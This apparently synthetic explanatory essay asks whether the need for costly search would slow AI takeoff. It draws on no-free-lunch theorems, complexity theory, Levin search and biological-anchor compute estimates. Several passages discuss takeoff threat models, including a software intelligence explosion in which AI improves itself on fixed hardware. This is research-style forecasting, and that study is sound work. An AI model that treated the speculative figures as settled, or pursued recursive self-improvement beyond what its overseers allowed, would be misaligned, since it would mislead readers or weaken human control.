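# Would a need for costly search slow AI takeoff?

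## What do search, wasted computation and takeoff mean, and how are they linked?

Takeoff is the passage from AI that roughly matches human ability to AI far beyond it. Its speed is the time this takes, and serious forecasts range from under a week to more than a decade. Much of that range comes from disagreement about computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs that occupy tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. If AI far beyond human ability has to cost many times that much, its builders must wait for chip factories and power stations, but if most of today's expense comes from inefficient methods, they may only need to find a better method.

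One reason to think the expense is permanent is that intelligence may depend on search.

### Search and its costs

Search means producing candidate answers, plans or designs, testing them, and keeping the better ones. For example, a person with ten similar keys searches by trying them in turn until one opens the door. Natural selection and trial and error in a workshop are also forms of search.

Suppose someone has ten keys and no clue which one opens a lock. If they never repeat a key, they find the right one after five and a half tries on average. This is an irreducible cost, meaning that no method could avoid it and get the same result. If they lose their place after every failure and pick a key at random again, the average rises to ten tries, and the extra four and a half are waste. The computing equivalent is algorithmic waste, which is computation that a better method would make unnecessary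 at the same level of ability.

Doing better than five and a half tries on average takes knowledge. Someone who has learned that this make of lock takes round-headed keys, of which the ring holds three, needs two tries on average. This is guided search, in which learned judgment decides which candidates to try first. Someone who has already found the right key can also mark it with paint and never search that ring again. This is amortisation, which means searching once, learning from the results, and answering later cases quickly without repeating the search. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper on getting AI models to give shorter answers, credits the idea to the cognitive scientists Gershman and Goodman (2014). Its everyday example is the chess expert who sees a strong move at a glance, because long practice at working out moves has turned into a fast habit.

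So the five and a half tries were irreducible only for somebody who knew nothing about locks. Claims that intelligence requires an irreducible amount of computation depend on the same unstated condition. For each such claim, we should ask what the searcher already knows and who did the work to learn it.

### Paying for computation

Training compute is the one-time computation that goes into making a model. Developers usually count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Inference compute, or test-time compute, is the computation used each time the finished model runs, for instance when somebody asks it to plan a trip. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* describes a short correct answer as amortised work, because the lengthy deliberation took place during training. A model that deliberates at length when it answers has to repeat that computation for every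 query.

Raw FLOP are a poor guide to what a developer will get for the money, because methods keep improving. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying actual computation by the efficiency gained from better methods and data. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains the multiplication. Suppose a new method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach an ability that used to take 10^25. The efficiency gain is ten, so a developer who uses 10^25 FLOP on the new method has 10^26 of effective compute. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed for a given ability. Most estimates put it at several-fold a year, with very wide error bars. Epoch AI points out that the name is a little misleading, because better data may account for most of the progress.

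### Three places where search happens

AI involves search in finding the design of a mind, in that mind's thinking about a problem, and in the research that improves AI.

Evolution found the design of the human brain by producing variants and keeping the ones that left more descendants. Training does the corresponding job for an AI model. It runs the model on examples, measures its errors, and adjusts its weights (the strengths of its internal connections) to reduce those errors. Training is far better guided than evolution because calculus shows which way to move every weight at each step, whereas mutations are random. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, looks more like trial and error. The model produces outputs, and the procedure rewards the good ones and penalises the bad.

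Bengio and colleagues give a small example of search in thinking. A riddle describes something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model that answered at once said "sugar cube" and gave a strained justification. A model that reasoned first considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and settled on the coffee bean. Other systems search more formally, using methods that *AIRL-S* (2025) describes. In best-of-N, the model writes N complete solutions, a learned scorer grades them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In beam search, the system keeps several partial solutions, generates candidate next steps, and drops the weaker branches. Both the proposals and the grades come from training, so the search is guided, but the rejected attempts still use computation. The amount grows with the number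 and length of the attempts, and the best way to use a fixed amount of computation depends on how hard the problem is, according to *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (2026).

AI research is a search by experiment. Researchers think of changes to their methods, try them, and keep what helps. This takes a lot of computation, because many ideas look good in small models but fail in large ones. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from a nonprofit group, uses "research taste" to mean skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. In this report's terms, research taste guides the search.

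Heavy computation may be unavoidable in one of these places and avoidable in another. Guessing a randomly chosen password requires working through the candidates, however little computation went into building the guesser, because it can learn nothing about this password from earlier ones. Chess at a glance is the reverse case, since a player needs years of practice before they can choose good moves with little computation. Research can also take the most effort when everything else takes little, which is roughly what Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, believes about human-level AI in *Foom and Doom 1* (2025). He thinks the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm, and guesses that an AI with the same algorithm could train from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card. But nobody has found the algorithm, despite decades of work and billions of dollars.

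### Long, smooth and late

"Slow takeoff" has at least three meanings, none of which implies the others. A takeoff can be long, with many years between human-level AI and far more capable AI. It can be smooth, with no sudden jump. Or it can be late, starting a long time from now.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last. In his book *Superintelligence*, as summarised by the research project AI Impacts, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano later proposed an economic test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. This is closer to a test of how smoothly growth speeds up. A takeoff that counts as slow under it could still change the world beyond recognition within ten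 years, which Bostrom would have called moderate.

The confusion was evident in September 2024 in the comments on a LessWrong forum post, *COT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds*. The post argued that longer chains of thought (COT), the written reasoning a model produces before its answer, would make the first human-level AI expensive to run. One reader asked whether the title should have said "smoother", since a new way of improving models surely brings human-level AI closer. The post's author replied that "slow" was the historical term, and agreed that a slow takeoff can come at an earlier date than a fast one. Another commenter was exasperated that people had kept using a word that had misled readers for years.

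Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, made the complaint at more length and proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead. In a smooth takeoff, people use each generation of AI to help build the next, so the process may well finish sooner. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* goes further and puts the "slow" curve above the "fast" one at every point. One reader of Raemon's post disagreed, answering that driving across America starting on Monday is slower than flying on Friday, even if the driver gets there first. That seems right as English, but it only works if everyone knows that "slow" describes the length of the journey and not the arrival time.

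Recent forecasters mostly treat the date when AI reaches a given capability separately from the length of the takeoff that follows. *Simpler AI timelines model* (2026), from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, predicts when AI will be able to automate AI research, but not how long it will take to get from there to superintelligence. The length of a takeoff also depends on the starting point chosen. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) measures from AI that can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that can do all of them. When Davidson counts only the tasks in AI research and development, takeoff is slower, with about a 10% chance of taking less than a year and a 70% chance of taking less than ten years.

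### The argument and its rival

The argument from costly search is about length:

1. General intelligence needs search.
2. No method can cut the cost of that search by much.
3. Computing power grows only so fast.
4. Therefore takeoff is slow, in the sense of long.

The conclusion follows only if the amount of search required rises steeply beyond human level. Takeoff starts at roughly human level, so the argument depends on how much more search is needed from there. If further progress took only four times as much search, two doublings of the supply of computing power would be enough.

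A little arithmetic shows where the pressure falls. Suppose that getting from human level to far beyond it takes K times as much effective compute, that computing power grows by a factor c each year, and that better methods add a factor a each year. Then

years of takeoff = log K ÷ (log c + log a).

With invented figures of K = 1,000 and c = 2, a takeoff with no improvement in methods (a = 1) lasts ten years. It lasts a little over three years if methods improve fourfold a year, and one year if a discovery cuts the computation needed by a factor of 500. People who expect the computation to be irreducible think K is large and a will soon fall towards 1, while their opponents expect a to jump.

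The formula treats a and c as independent, but they may not be. Research into better methods uses chips for experiments, so a chip shortage could slow both. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) includes this link in a model of the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate. In its model, if the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of task length. In the formula above, that would double the length of takeoff. The result relies on a period when compute and task length both grew steadily, so it can't show whether much better researchers would need fewer experiments.

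The opposing argument has the same form:

1. General intelligence needs far less search than present systems carry out.
2. Better methods can remove most of the excess, and finding them need not take long.
3. The chips that already exist are enough to run those methods.
4. Therefore takeoff can be fast, however slowly the supply of chips grows.

Byrnes holds an extreme version. He expects the right algorithm to match people with a thousandth of the training compute that developers used for language models in 2022. He thinks getting from its first impressive result to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of further research, and getting from seeming irrelevance to superintelligence would take two years at most. These are guesses based on his understanding of the brain. His challenge to people who expect a smooth takeoff is harder to dismiss. He argues that a smooth takeoff needs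 some bottleneck that lets AI become impressive but then holds it back from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't see what it would be. Irreducible search is a candidate for that bottleneck.

A fast takeoff could also happen without Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm. AI that does AI research could improve its own software, and the improved AI could do the next round of research faster, on a fixed stock of chips. This is called a software intelligence explosion. In simulations by the AI Futures Project, the step from AI that can fully automate AI research to superintelligence sometimes takes months and sometimes stalls until more computing power arrives. The outcome depends largely on whether research taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find.

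Davidson's central guess is that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 methods. If he lowers that estimate to 10^31, he forecasts a significantly faster takeoff, with about a 40% chance that it lasts less than a year and a 90% chance that it lasts less than ten years.

Theory can partly answer whether general intelligence needs a large amount of search, because it can prove that some problems have no shortcut. The premise that nobody can greatly reduce the computation needed can be tested in more ways than any other. One test is how much computation evolution used to find general intelligence and how much the brain uses to run it. Others are whether a model can learn the results of search instead of repeating it, how much ability longer thinking adds, and how fast the computation needed for a given ability has fallen so far. Few people dispute that chip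 supply is limited, but it is an open question whether this also limits research, or whether enough good researchers, human or artificial, could manage with fewer experiments. The difficulty of improving AI beyond human level matters as much as any of this for the length of takeoff, and it is the hardest part to measure because nobody has done it yet.

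## Why might general intelligence need costly search?

Nobody can be sure that an idea will work before somebody tries it or something like it. The American psychologist Donald Campbell built a theory of knowledge on this claim in 1960, and later theorems about search and prediction seem to support it. But each of these arguments allows for knowledge to reduce the effort that search takes, and the theory gives much less guidance on the size of that reduction.

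### Blind trials

According to Campbell's theory of blind variation and selective retention, species, animals and scientists all gain knowledge by producing variants without knowing which will succeed, then keeping the successful ones. Gary Cziko quotes Campbell's claim that this process is fundamental to "all genuine increases in knowledge" in *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of *Without Miracles* (1995). The reasoning is that going beyond what you know means trying things whose results you can't foresee, because if you could foresee them, you would already have the knowledge.

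Stated this way, the claim is close to true by definition. It becomes testable once "blind" has a definite meaning. For Campbell, a blind trial need not be random, but it does not use the direction of the previous error to correct the next attempt. Training a neural network breaks this condition at every step, because it uses calculus to work out which adjustments would reduce the error. Cziko accepts this counterexample and adds others. Someone can push a blank key into a lock and use the marks left on it to cut a key that fits, without trying a whole ring of keys. Copying a program to a second computer gives that computer a new ability without any trials.

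Cziko concludes that Campbell goes too far if he means that everything that produces a good fit must itself work by selection. But Cziko defends the weaker claim that the shortcuts came from earlier selection. The copied program, for instance, exists because a programmer spent a long time debugging it. The computer scientist Eric Baum takes a similar view of evolution and the human mind. Cziko also objects that a neural network can get stuck at a poor solution, so that someone has to start again from new random weights. This objection is much weaker now, because developers of the largest models don't train dozens of them from different starting points and keep the best, and at present prices they could hardly afford to.

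Bickhard and Campbell made the weaker claim in *Variations in Variation and Selection* that variation and selection is the kind of explanation best suited to cases of fit. This helps us find the origin of an ability, but not predict how much search the next one will need.

Campbell did consider guided search. His example was the Logic Theorist, an early program by Herbert Simon and colleagues that proved theorems in logic. It kept any step that made a formula more similar to the target and discarded any step that made it less similar. This rule avoided a great deal of search, but it also ruled out every proof that has to move away from the target first. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020), a blog post about how to interpret Campbell, quotes his description of such rules as "already achieved wisdom". He thought new discoveries still needed blind trials among the options that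 the rule left open. He used the general term "vicarious selector" for retained knowledge such as these rules, and Principia Cybernetica Web lists it among the three basic ideas of his framework.

Campbell's theory doesn't include an estimate of how many blind trials are still needed after guidance has narrowed the search. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, wrote that more than fifty years of controversy had settled nothing, perhaps because neither side had properly defined creativity or blindness. He proposed describing each idea by the probability that the thinker produces it, its eventual usefulness, and how much the thinker knows about that usefulness beforehand. Blindness then becomes a matter of degree, and the number of attempts needed varies with it. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing the right idea, finding it takes 100 attempts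 on average. At 20% it takes five. Campbell gives a good reason why the chance is rarely 100%, but doesn't show that it has to stay near 1%.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to prove that nobody can raise that chance on every kind of problem. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that any two search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

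A small case shows why. Three boxes each hold either a prize or nothing, so there are eight ways to fill them. A searcher opens the first box and finds a prize, which happens in four of the eight cases. In two of those four the second box also holds a prize, and in the other two it is empty. The searcher has learned nothing about the second box, so no rule for what to open next beats any other. The theorem extends this to any finite set of candidates and scores:

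Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here f is a problem, which gives every candidate a score, and both sums run over all possible problems. a₁ and a₂ are two search methods, m is the number of different candidates tried, and d is the list of scores found. Because m doesn't count repeats, the theorem ignores any effort wasted on trying the same candidate twice. One odd consequence is that, averaged over all possible problems, a person looking for the highest point does no better by walking uphill than by walking downhill.

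The obvious reply is that nobody faces all possible problems. Cziko compares a thief guessing a four-digit PIN with a farmer looking for the best amount of fertiliser. The thief may have to try all 10,000 numbers, because a wrong guess gives no clue about the next one. The farmer can keep adding fertiliser until the yield starts to drop. A little more feedback would make the thief's problem easy too. If the cash machine confirmed each correct digit separately, 40 tries would always be enough.

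Most problems in the no-free-lunch average are even less helpful than the PIN, since their scores are pure noise. *A No-Free-Lunch theorem for non-uniform distributions of target functions* (2004) shows that all methods do equally well over a set of problems if and only if shuffling the scores among the candidates always produces another problem in the set. Very few sets meet this condition. Maps of real mountains don't, because shuffling the heights on a map of the Alps does not produce a map of another mountain range.

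Wolpert and Macready knew that real problems are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. They argued that structure helps only if someone knows what it is and builds it into the search method. When they averaged over all possible kinds of structure, the methods again performed equally well. So knowing that the world has patterns is not enough to justify any particular way of searching. It also takes knowledge of which patterns the world has, and that knowledge has to come from somewhere.

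Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that a designer may have to supply very little inductive bias. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Random data almost never have a short program, and at most about one string in 500,000 can be compressed by 20 bits or more. Real data compress well, even across unrelated fields. In one experiment, the researchers arranged tables of advertising clicks and airline delays as if they were images, then trained vision networks on them. The networks still learned patterns that provably carried over to new data. The language model GPT-3 favoured simple number sequences, as did untrained language models with random weights. A single broad preference for simple patterns may be enough for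 one learner to handle many kinds of problem.

I think that disposes of no-free-lunch as an argument against general intelligence.

It is weaker evidence that intelligence takes little search, because Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a program, not how long the program takes to find. The output of a good cipher looks random, yet a short program and a 128-bit key can reproduce all of it. Finding the key by trial and error could take 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) attempts. Natural patterns aren't deliberately encrypted, and current learning systems find many of them with a manageable amount of compute. But nobody has proved that the remaining patterns are as easy to find.

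### What guidance saves

Suppose a planner has to choose six moves in a row, with 30 options for each. There are 30^6 possible sequences, or about 729 million. In general, the number is b^d, where b is the branching factor (the options at each step) and d is the depth (the number of steps). A planner with enough judgment to consider only three options per move has 3^6 = 729 sequences to check.

| Options per step | Sequences at six steps | Extra steps from 100 times the computation | Full steps within 729 million sequences |
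|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 729 million | 1.4 | 6 |
| 3 | 729 | 4.2 | 18 |
| 1.5 (on average) | about 11 | 11.4 | 50 |

Good judgment cuts the computation needed for the six-move search by a factor of a million, and for a twelve-move search by a factor of a trillion. Game programs with learned judgment save computation in this way. Anyone who thinks that present AI wastes most of its computation can cite savings of this size.

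The computation needed still grows exponentially with the number of moves, though. A hundredfold increase in computation lets the planner with 30 options look only log 100 ÷ log 30, or about 1.4, moves further ahead. The planner with three options can look about 4.2 moves further. If computing power doubles every year, the planner with three options gains roughly 0.6 of a move a year. Hardware alone gives slow, steady progress here, while a discovery that halves the options from 3 to 1.5 lets the planner look 50 moves ahead instead of 18 on the same chips.

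Guidance can also discard the right move. If the planner keeps the right move 95% of the time at each step, it keeps every right move in a six-step plan about 74% of the time, and in an eighteen-step plan only about 40% of the time. The Logic Theorist had this problem with roundabout proofs. Keeping more options at each step reduces the risk, but the search then needs more computation.

However, the b^d estimate applies only when every choice affects all the others, and many plans can be split into independent parts. With three options per step, an 18-step plan has about 387 million possible sequences. If it splits into three independent plans of six steps, a search has to check only 3 × 729 = 2,187. Much human planning probably works because someone has noticed where to split the problem.

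### Hard problems with easy cases

For many problems, most computer scientists believe that no method removes the exponential growth. For example, a driver who wants the shortest route through 20 stops has about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders to choose from. A method from 1962 needs only around 420 million steps because it stores the best partial routes instead of recomputing them. But with 40 stops, it needs about four million times as many steps as with 20.

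This is the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard. A fast method for solving every case would give a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that no such method exists. General planning looks at least as hard. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that, in a standard formal language for planning, deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, and every known general method takes exponential time in the worst case.

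The writer Ramez Naam used this kind of reasoning to argue against a sudden takeoff. Suppose the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% as intelligent as the AI. Naam thought the difficulty might even grow exponentially.

Gwern argues against this in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. An AI can copy itself, so its next design need not be worse than itself. The larger objection is that hardness theorems concern exact answers in the worst cases, which people seldom need. Solvers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a route for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Gwern also cites a 2012 program by Jussi Rintanen that turned planning tasks into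 logical formulas and solved one with nearly 20 million variables without ever having to undo a wrong choice. Agents can also change a problem to make it easier. For example, a warehouse owner can paint lines on the floor so that robots don't have to solve a difficult vision problem.

These results are impressive, but they come from problems that have a precise score and that researchers have studied for decades. AI designers have no formula for calculating how good a design is before anyone builds it. So route planning shows that a very hard worst case may not matter in practice, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of AI design.

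Gwern also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that machines could overtake people without solving every hard problem, as long as their rules of thumb were better than ours. Small advantages can also add up. Gwern calculates that a chess engine expected to win 94% of its games against the strongest human player would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Seeing four moves further might give a planner a disproportionately large advantage.

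These arguments make a strong case against the idea that complexity theory keeps AI near human level, but a weaker one for a fast takeoff. Gwern objects, for example, that Naam holds computation fixed, when a powerful agent could obtain thousands or millions of times more. But if computing power doubles every year, a millionfold increase takes twenty years, so an AI that depended on getting more computation would have a slow takeoff. Approximation and better rules of thumb could make takeoff fast. Gwern gives good examples of these but doesn't estimate how quickly new ones would be found.

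### Searching for the method itself

Since better methods save so much, it could make sense to have a computer search for them. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a way to do this for any problem whose answers are quick to check. His universal search runs every possible program side by side, and gives each one a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of length. If some program of L bits solves the problem in t steps, universal search solves it in roughly 2^L × t steps. Because the factor 2^L stays the same however large the problem gets, universal search is as fast as the best program anyone could write, up to a constant factor.

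Even for a program of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, the constant is around 10^30. If that program took a million steps to run, universal search would take around 10^36, which is Tom Davidson's central guess for the number of operations needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks. For a program of 1,000 bits, the constant has more than 300 digits.

But somebody who already knew 90 of the 100 bits would face a factor of only 1,024. The search also only has to be done once, because whoever finds the program can then run it in t steps. And nobody has to search this way. Training a neural network also finds a program of sorts, but it follows the slope of the error instead of listing every possibility. Nobody knows how far training falls short of the best possible method.

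Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, showed in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that powerful predictors must be long programs. The paper concerns programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next one. For any such predictor, a second program can run it and output the opposite of every prediction. The second program is only slightly longer than the predictor, and the predictor gets every symbol of its output wrong. So every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence, and a predictor able to learn all sequences of complexity up to n bits must itself be about n bits long, even with unlimited data and computing time.

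The proof uses a sequence constructed specifically to make the predictor fail. The weather does not respond to forecasts in this way, although opponents in a game or a market may come closer to doing so. Legg also shows that a simple predictor can learn some sequences far more complex than itself, such as a long random string that repeats forever. Long programs are also easy to store today. A program of a billion bits takes up 125 megabytes.

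Legg notes that the same proof works for running time. To predict every sequence that a machine can produce with a given amount of time per symbol, a predictor needs about that much time per symbol. This minimum requirement applies to computation and not just to length, but it grows in proportion to the time the sequences take to produce, much more slowly than the exponential growth in the planning example.

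### One algorithm or many

Legg's theorem shows that no short predictor works on every conceivable sequence, but one might still be enough for the actual world. General intelligence would then be compact, meaning that one method works across many fields and any improvement to it raises ability in all of them. General intelligence might instead be a collection of specialised skills. Each skill would then need its own search, and getting better at chess would not improve ability in chemistry.

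People who favour the collection view tend to expect a slow takeoff. Some hold what they call the Hard Intelligence Hypothesis, that resources spent on increasing intelligence bring less than proportional returns. They expect each generation of AI to take longer than the last to produce its successor, and each improvement to be smaller.

Evidence from the human brain gives them some support. Damage to one region can leave people unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise objects, and in very rare cases the reverse happens. Yet a general learner could have produced these specialised skills. In people born blind, the part of the brain that normally handles vision takes on other work, such as reading Braille. A better learner of that kind would pick up every skill faster, even if the skills had little in common. AI seems to have moved towards general learners. Goldblum and colleagues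 describe how a single type of network, the transformer, took over tasks that used to need separate, specially designed methods.

The Hard Intelligence Hypothesis also depends heavily on the choice of scale. Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but it lets the agent take about 100 steps, rather than about 10, before its chance of a mistake reaches 10%. Whether those returns are small or large depends on whether you care about single steps or whole projects.

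A takeoff may not slow even if returns really do shrink. If each generation of AI takes three times as much research to design as the one before, but does research four times as fast, the gaps between generations get shorter.

The theory shows that some search is unavoidable on some problems. There is no shortcut to guessing a random PIN, and there is probably none for the worst cases of planning either. But the theory doesn't give the value of b in b^d for general intelligence, which is the number of options a system would still have to try at each step after learning everything it could from the searches of others. It also doesn't show that going far beyond human ability requires solving the worst cases, which people didn't need to solve to reach their own abilities.

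## Do evolution and the brain show how much of the cost can be avoided?

We can't calculate from theory how much search general intelligence needs, but we can estimate how much it took to produce the human brain. The brain evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and each person's brain then takes a few decades to mature. By the usual estimates, evolution used about 10^17 times as much computation as one person does growing up. If AI developers have to repeat something like evolution, most of that computation is unavoidable. If they only have to match what a person uses growing up, they have already used enough, and any computation beyond that is unnecessary.

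### A lifetime and half a billion years

Both estimates start with the speed of a brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating it. The method he takes most seriously counts signals between nerve cells. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell signals to another, and each carries a signal between once every ten seconds and twice a second. The total is roughly 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If a computer needs between one and a hundred operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

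Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. Some other design might need less than the brain does, so he isn't estimating a minimum. He also warns that the right software may be very hard to create. In 2020 a chip that did 10^14 FLOP per second cost about $10,000, so ten of them could in principle match a brain, as long as memory and the movement of data didn't limit them.

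Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used this speed to estimate the training compute that transformative AI (TAI) would need with the methods of 2020. By transformative she means having at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Her "lifetime anchor" is the computation that a brain does from birth to the age of about 32, which is 10^9 seconds:

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

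Her "evolution anchor" is the computation of every nervous system since the first neurons, some 600 million years ago, or about 10^16 seconds. Most animals in that time have been tiny. Cotra therefore takes the average ancestor to be something like a nematode, a small worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10^4 FLOP per second, and assumes that 10^21 of them were alive at any moment:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP.

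Seven billion human brains together do about 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, slightly less than the nematodes' 10^25.

Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, checked the total by converting the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun into computation. This gives an upper limit of 2 × 10^40 FLOP at the efficiency of a human body, or 6 × 10^40 at the efficiency of a brain. These calculations are crude, but they suggest that 10^41 is not wildly too low as an estimate of the computation that nervous systems did.

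The estimate of 10^41 FLOP may still be too low for a rerun of evolution. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (Sempere, 2022) objects that a rerun would have to simulate the animals' environment too. Ahuja and Schmidt report that, by Sempere's figures, this adds between 5 × 10^27 and at least 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is negligible next to 10^41. Another critic's molecule-by-molecule simulation of the whole Earth would need 10^60 FLOP. The compute needed depends on how crude a simulated environment can be and still produce clever animals. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on that question and made no progress.

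Cotra's other estimates fall between the two anchors:

| What the estimate is based on | FLOP |
|---|---|
| One human lifetime, to age 32 | 10^24 |
| The same, after Cotra's allowance for cruder engineering | 10^27 |
| Training a neural network somewhat larger than a brain | 10^31 to 10^38 |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 |

The ends are so far apart because they count different things. According to Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's work, one end covers every branch of the tree of life that has neurons, and the other covers 32 years of one person out of the roughly 100 billion who have ever lived. A factor of 10^17 is about 56 doublings. At one doubling every two years, closing the gap with hardware alone would take 113 years. According to the reference page *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman similarly concluded in 2012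 that matching evolution's computation would take more than a century of Moore's Law. OpenAI's GPT-4, which finished training in 2022, had already used about twenty times the lifetime figure.

Cotra gives neither anchor much weight. She puts 5% on the lifetime anchor, even after multiplying its computation estimate by a thousand, because AI systems learned much more slowly than people. GPT-3 read about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and the game-playing system AlphaStar played 10,000 lifetimes' worth of the video game StarCraft. She also argues that if a lifetime's computation were anywhere near enough, some company would have spent the money by 2020 and made a fortune. This is good evidence about the methods of 2020, but it can't show how much computation a method nobody had yet thought of would need.

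She puts 10% on the evolution anchor, and another 10% on the chance that even 10^41 FLOP would fall short.

### What evolution's search produced

A newborn brain already has a lot of structure, so the lifetime figure leaves out the work that went into its design. In *What Is Thought?* (2004), Eric Baum argues that the mind is a program and that evolution encoded most of it in our DNA. The program is tiny compared with the range of situations it can handle. Baum thinks a program can only be that compact if it exploits real structure in the world, much as a law of motion replaces a long list of observations. Such programs are extremely hard to find, and evolution could run far more trials than any laboratory.

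On Baum's account, children learn so quickly because the inherited program rules out nearly every possibility in advance, and they only have to choose among the few that make sense. For instance, a toddler who hears "rabbit" as one runs past takes the word to mean the animal, not its ears, running, or the time of day. In terms of the planner choosing six moves, evolution amortised the search over hundreds of millions of years by cutting the options per step from 30 to three, which left every child since with a smaller tree to search.

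Baum gives a good reason not to treat 10^24 FLOP as all the computation needed to produce a mind. But there are signs that evolution's search used far more computation than necessary. Cotra points out that the number of worms depended on the food supply, not on how many trials a search for intelligence needed. Selection was also a noisy test of intelligence, since a clever animal can still drown in a flood. AlphaStar's training run used less computation than one second of evolution. At evolution's rate of progress, it should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals, yet it played StarCraft at a professional level.

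AI developers can't simply copy what evolution found. Biologists have had the human genome sequence for more than twenty years, but nobody knows how to turn it into a learning algorithm. Developers do have a great deal of human-written text, which may give them part of the benefit of evolution's search without repeating it.

### The trouble with being a survivor

Evolution produced human intelligence, but that may not make 10^41 FLOP a safe upper limit for blind search. Shulman and Bostrom argued that this kind of inference is unsafe because of an observation selection effect, since observers can only find themselves on planets where intelligence evolved, however rare those planets are.

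Suppose that only one in a million planets with simple animals ever produces a species able to ask about its origins. Each of those species would see that evolution had succeeded on its own planet, just as it would if success had been certain. But a developer who reran evolution on a computer would need a million attempts on average, or 10^47 FLOP in total. This is the top of the range that Ahuja and Schmidt report for this correction.

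Other animals provide some evidence that avoids this problem, because clever octopuses didn't have to evolve for anyone to ask the question. Shulman notes in a set of slides that octopuses, crows and elephants all became fairly intelligent, starting from a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm. Perhaps human-level intelligence is also fairly easy to evolve, but the step from crow to human could be the hard one. The common ancestor could also have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend, in which case octopuses and crows are not independent successes.

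There is also no agreement on how to reason from one's own existence. On one view, existing at all is evidence that the universe contains many observers, which makes it more likely that intelligence evolves easily. On rival views, one's existence does not make this more likely, so much of the objection still stands.

However large the correction is, it applies only to plans to rerun evolution, because it weakens the argument that blind search on this scale is certain to work. It doesn't raise the cost for a researcher who has found another way to build a learning system.

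### The last few million years

Takeoff starts at roughly human level, so the search needed to evolve the first nervous systems matters less here than the search needed for the latest improvements. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argues that these improvements took little search. On the opposing view, most search spaces are exponentially large, so each equal gain in performance takes a multiple of the previous effort, and an AI that reinvests its gains in improving itself soon stops making progress. Yudkowsky replies that if intelligence worked this way, human evolution should have slowed down dramatically.

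But fossil dates put the steps from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* at very roughly two million years each, so the second did not take ten times as long as the first. Brain volume grew from about 450 cubic centimetres to 900 in the first step, and to 1,350 in the second. Yudkowsky calls this version of his argument "incredibly oversimplified", but says a more careful analysis reaches about the same conclusion.

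A rough count of the computation makes his case look stronger. Suppose 100,000 of our ancestors were alive at any given time since their line split from the chimpanzees' six or seven million years ago, and each had a brain as fast as a modern one. The population figure is a guess. Over those 2 × 10^14 seconds, their brains would have done about 2 × 10^34 FLOP, or one part in five million of Cotra's total for evolution. Almost all of evolution's computation went into traits that apes already had, and most of it went into traits that worms already had.

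This is the best biological evidence that going beyond human level need not take an enormous search.

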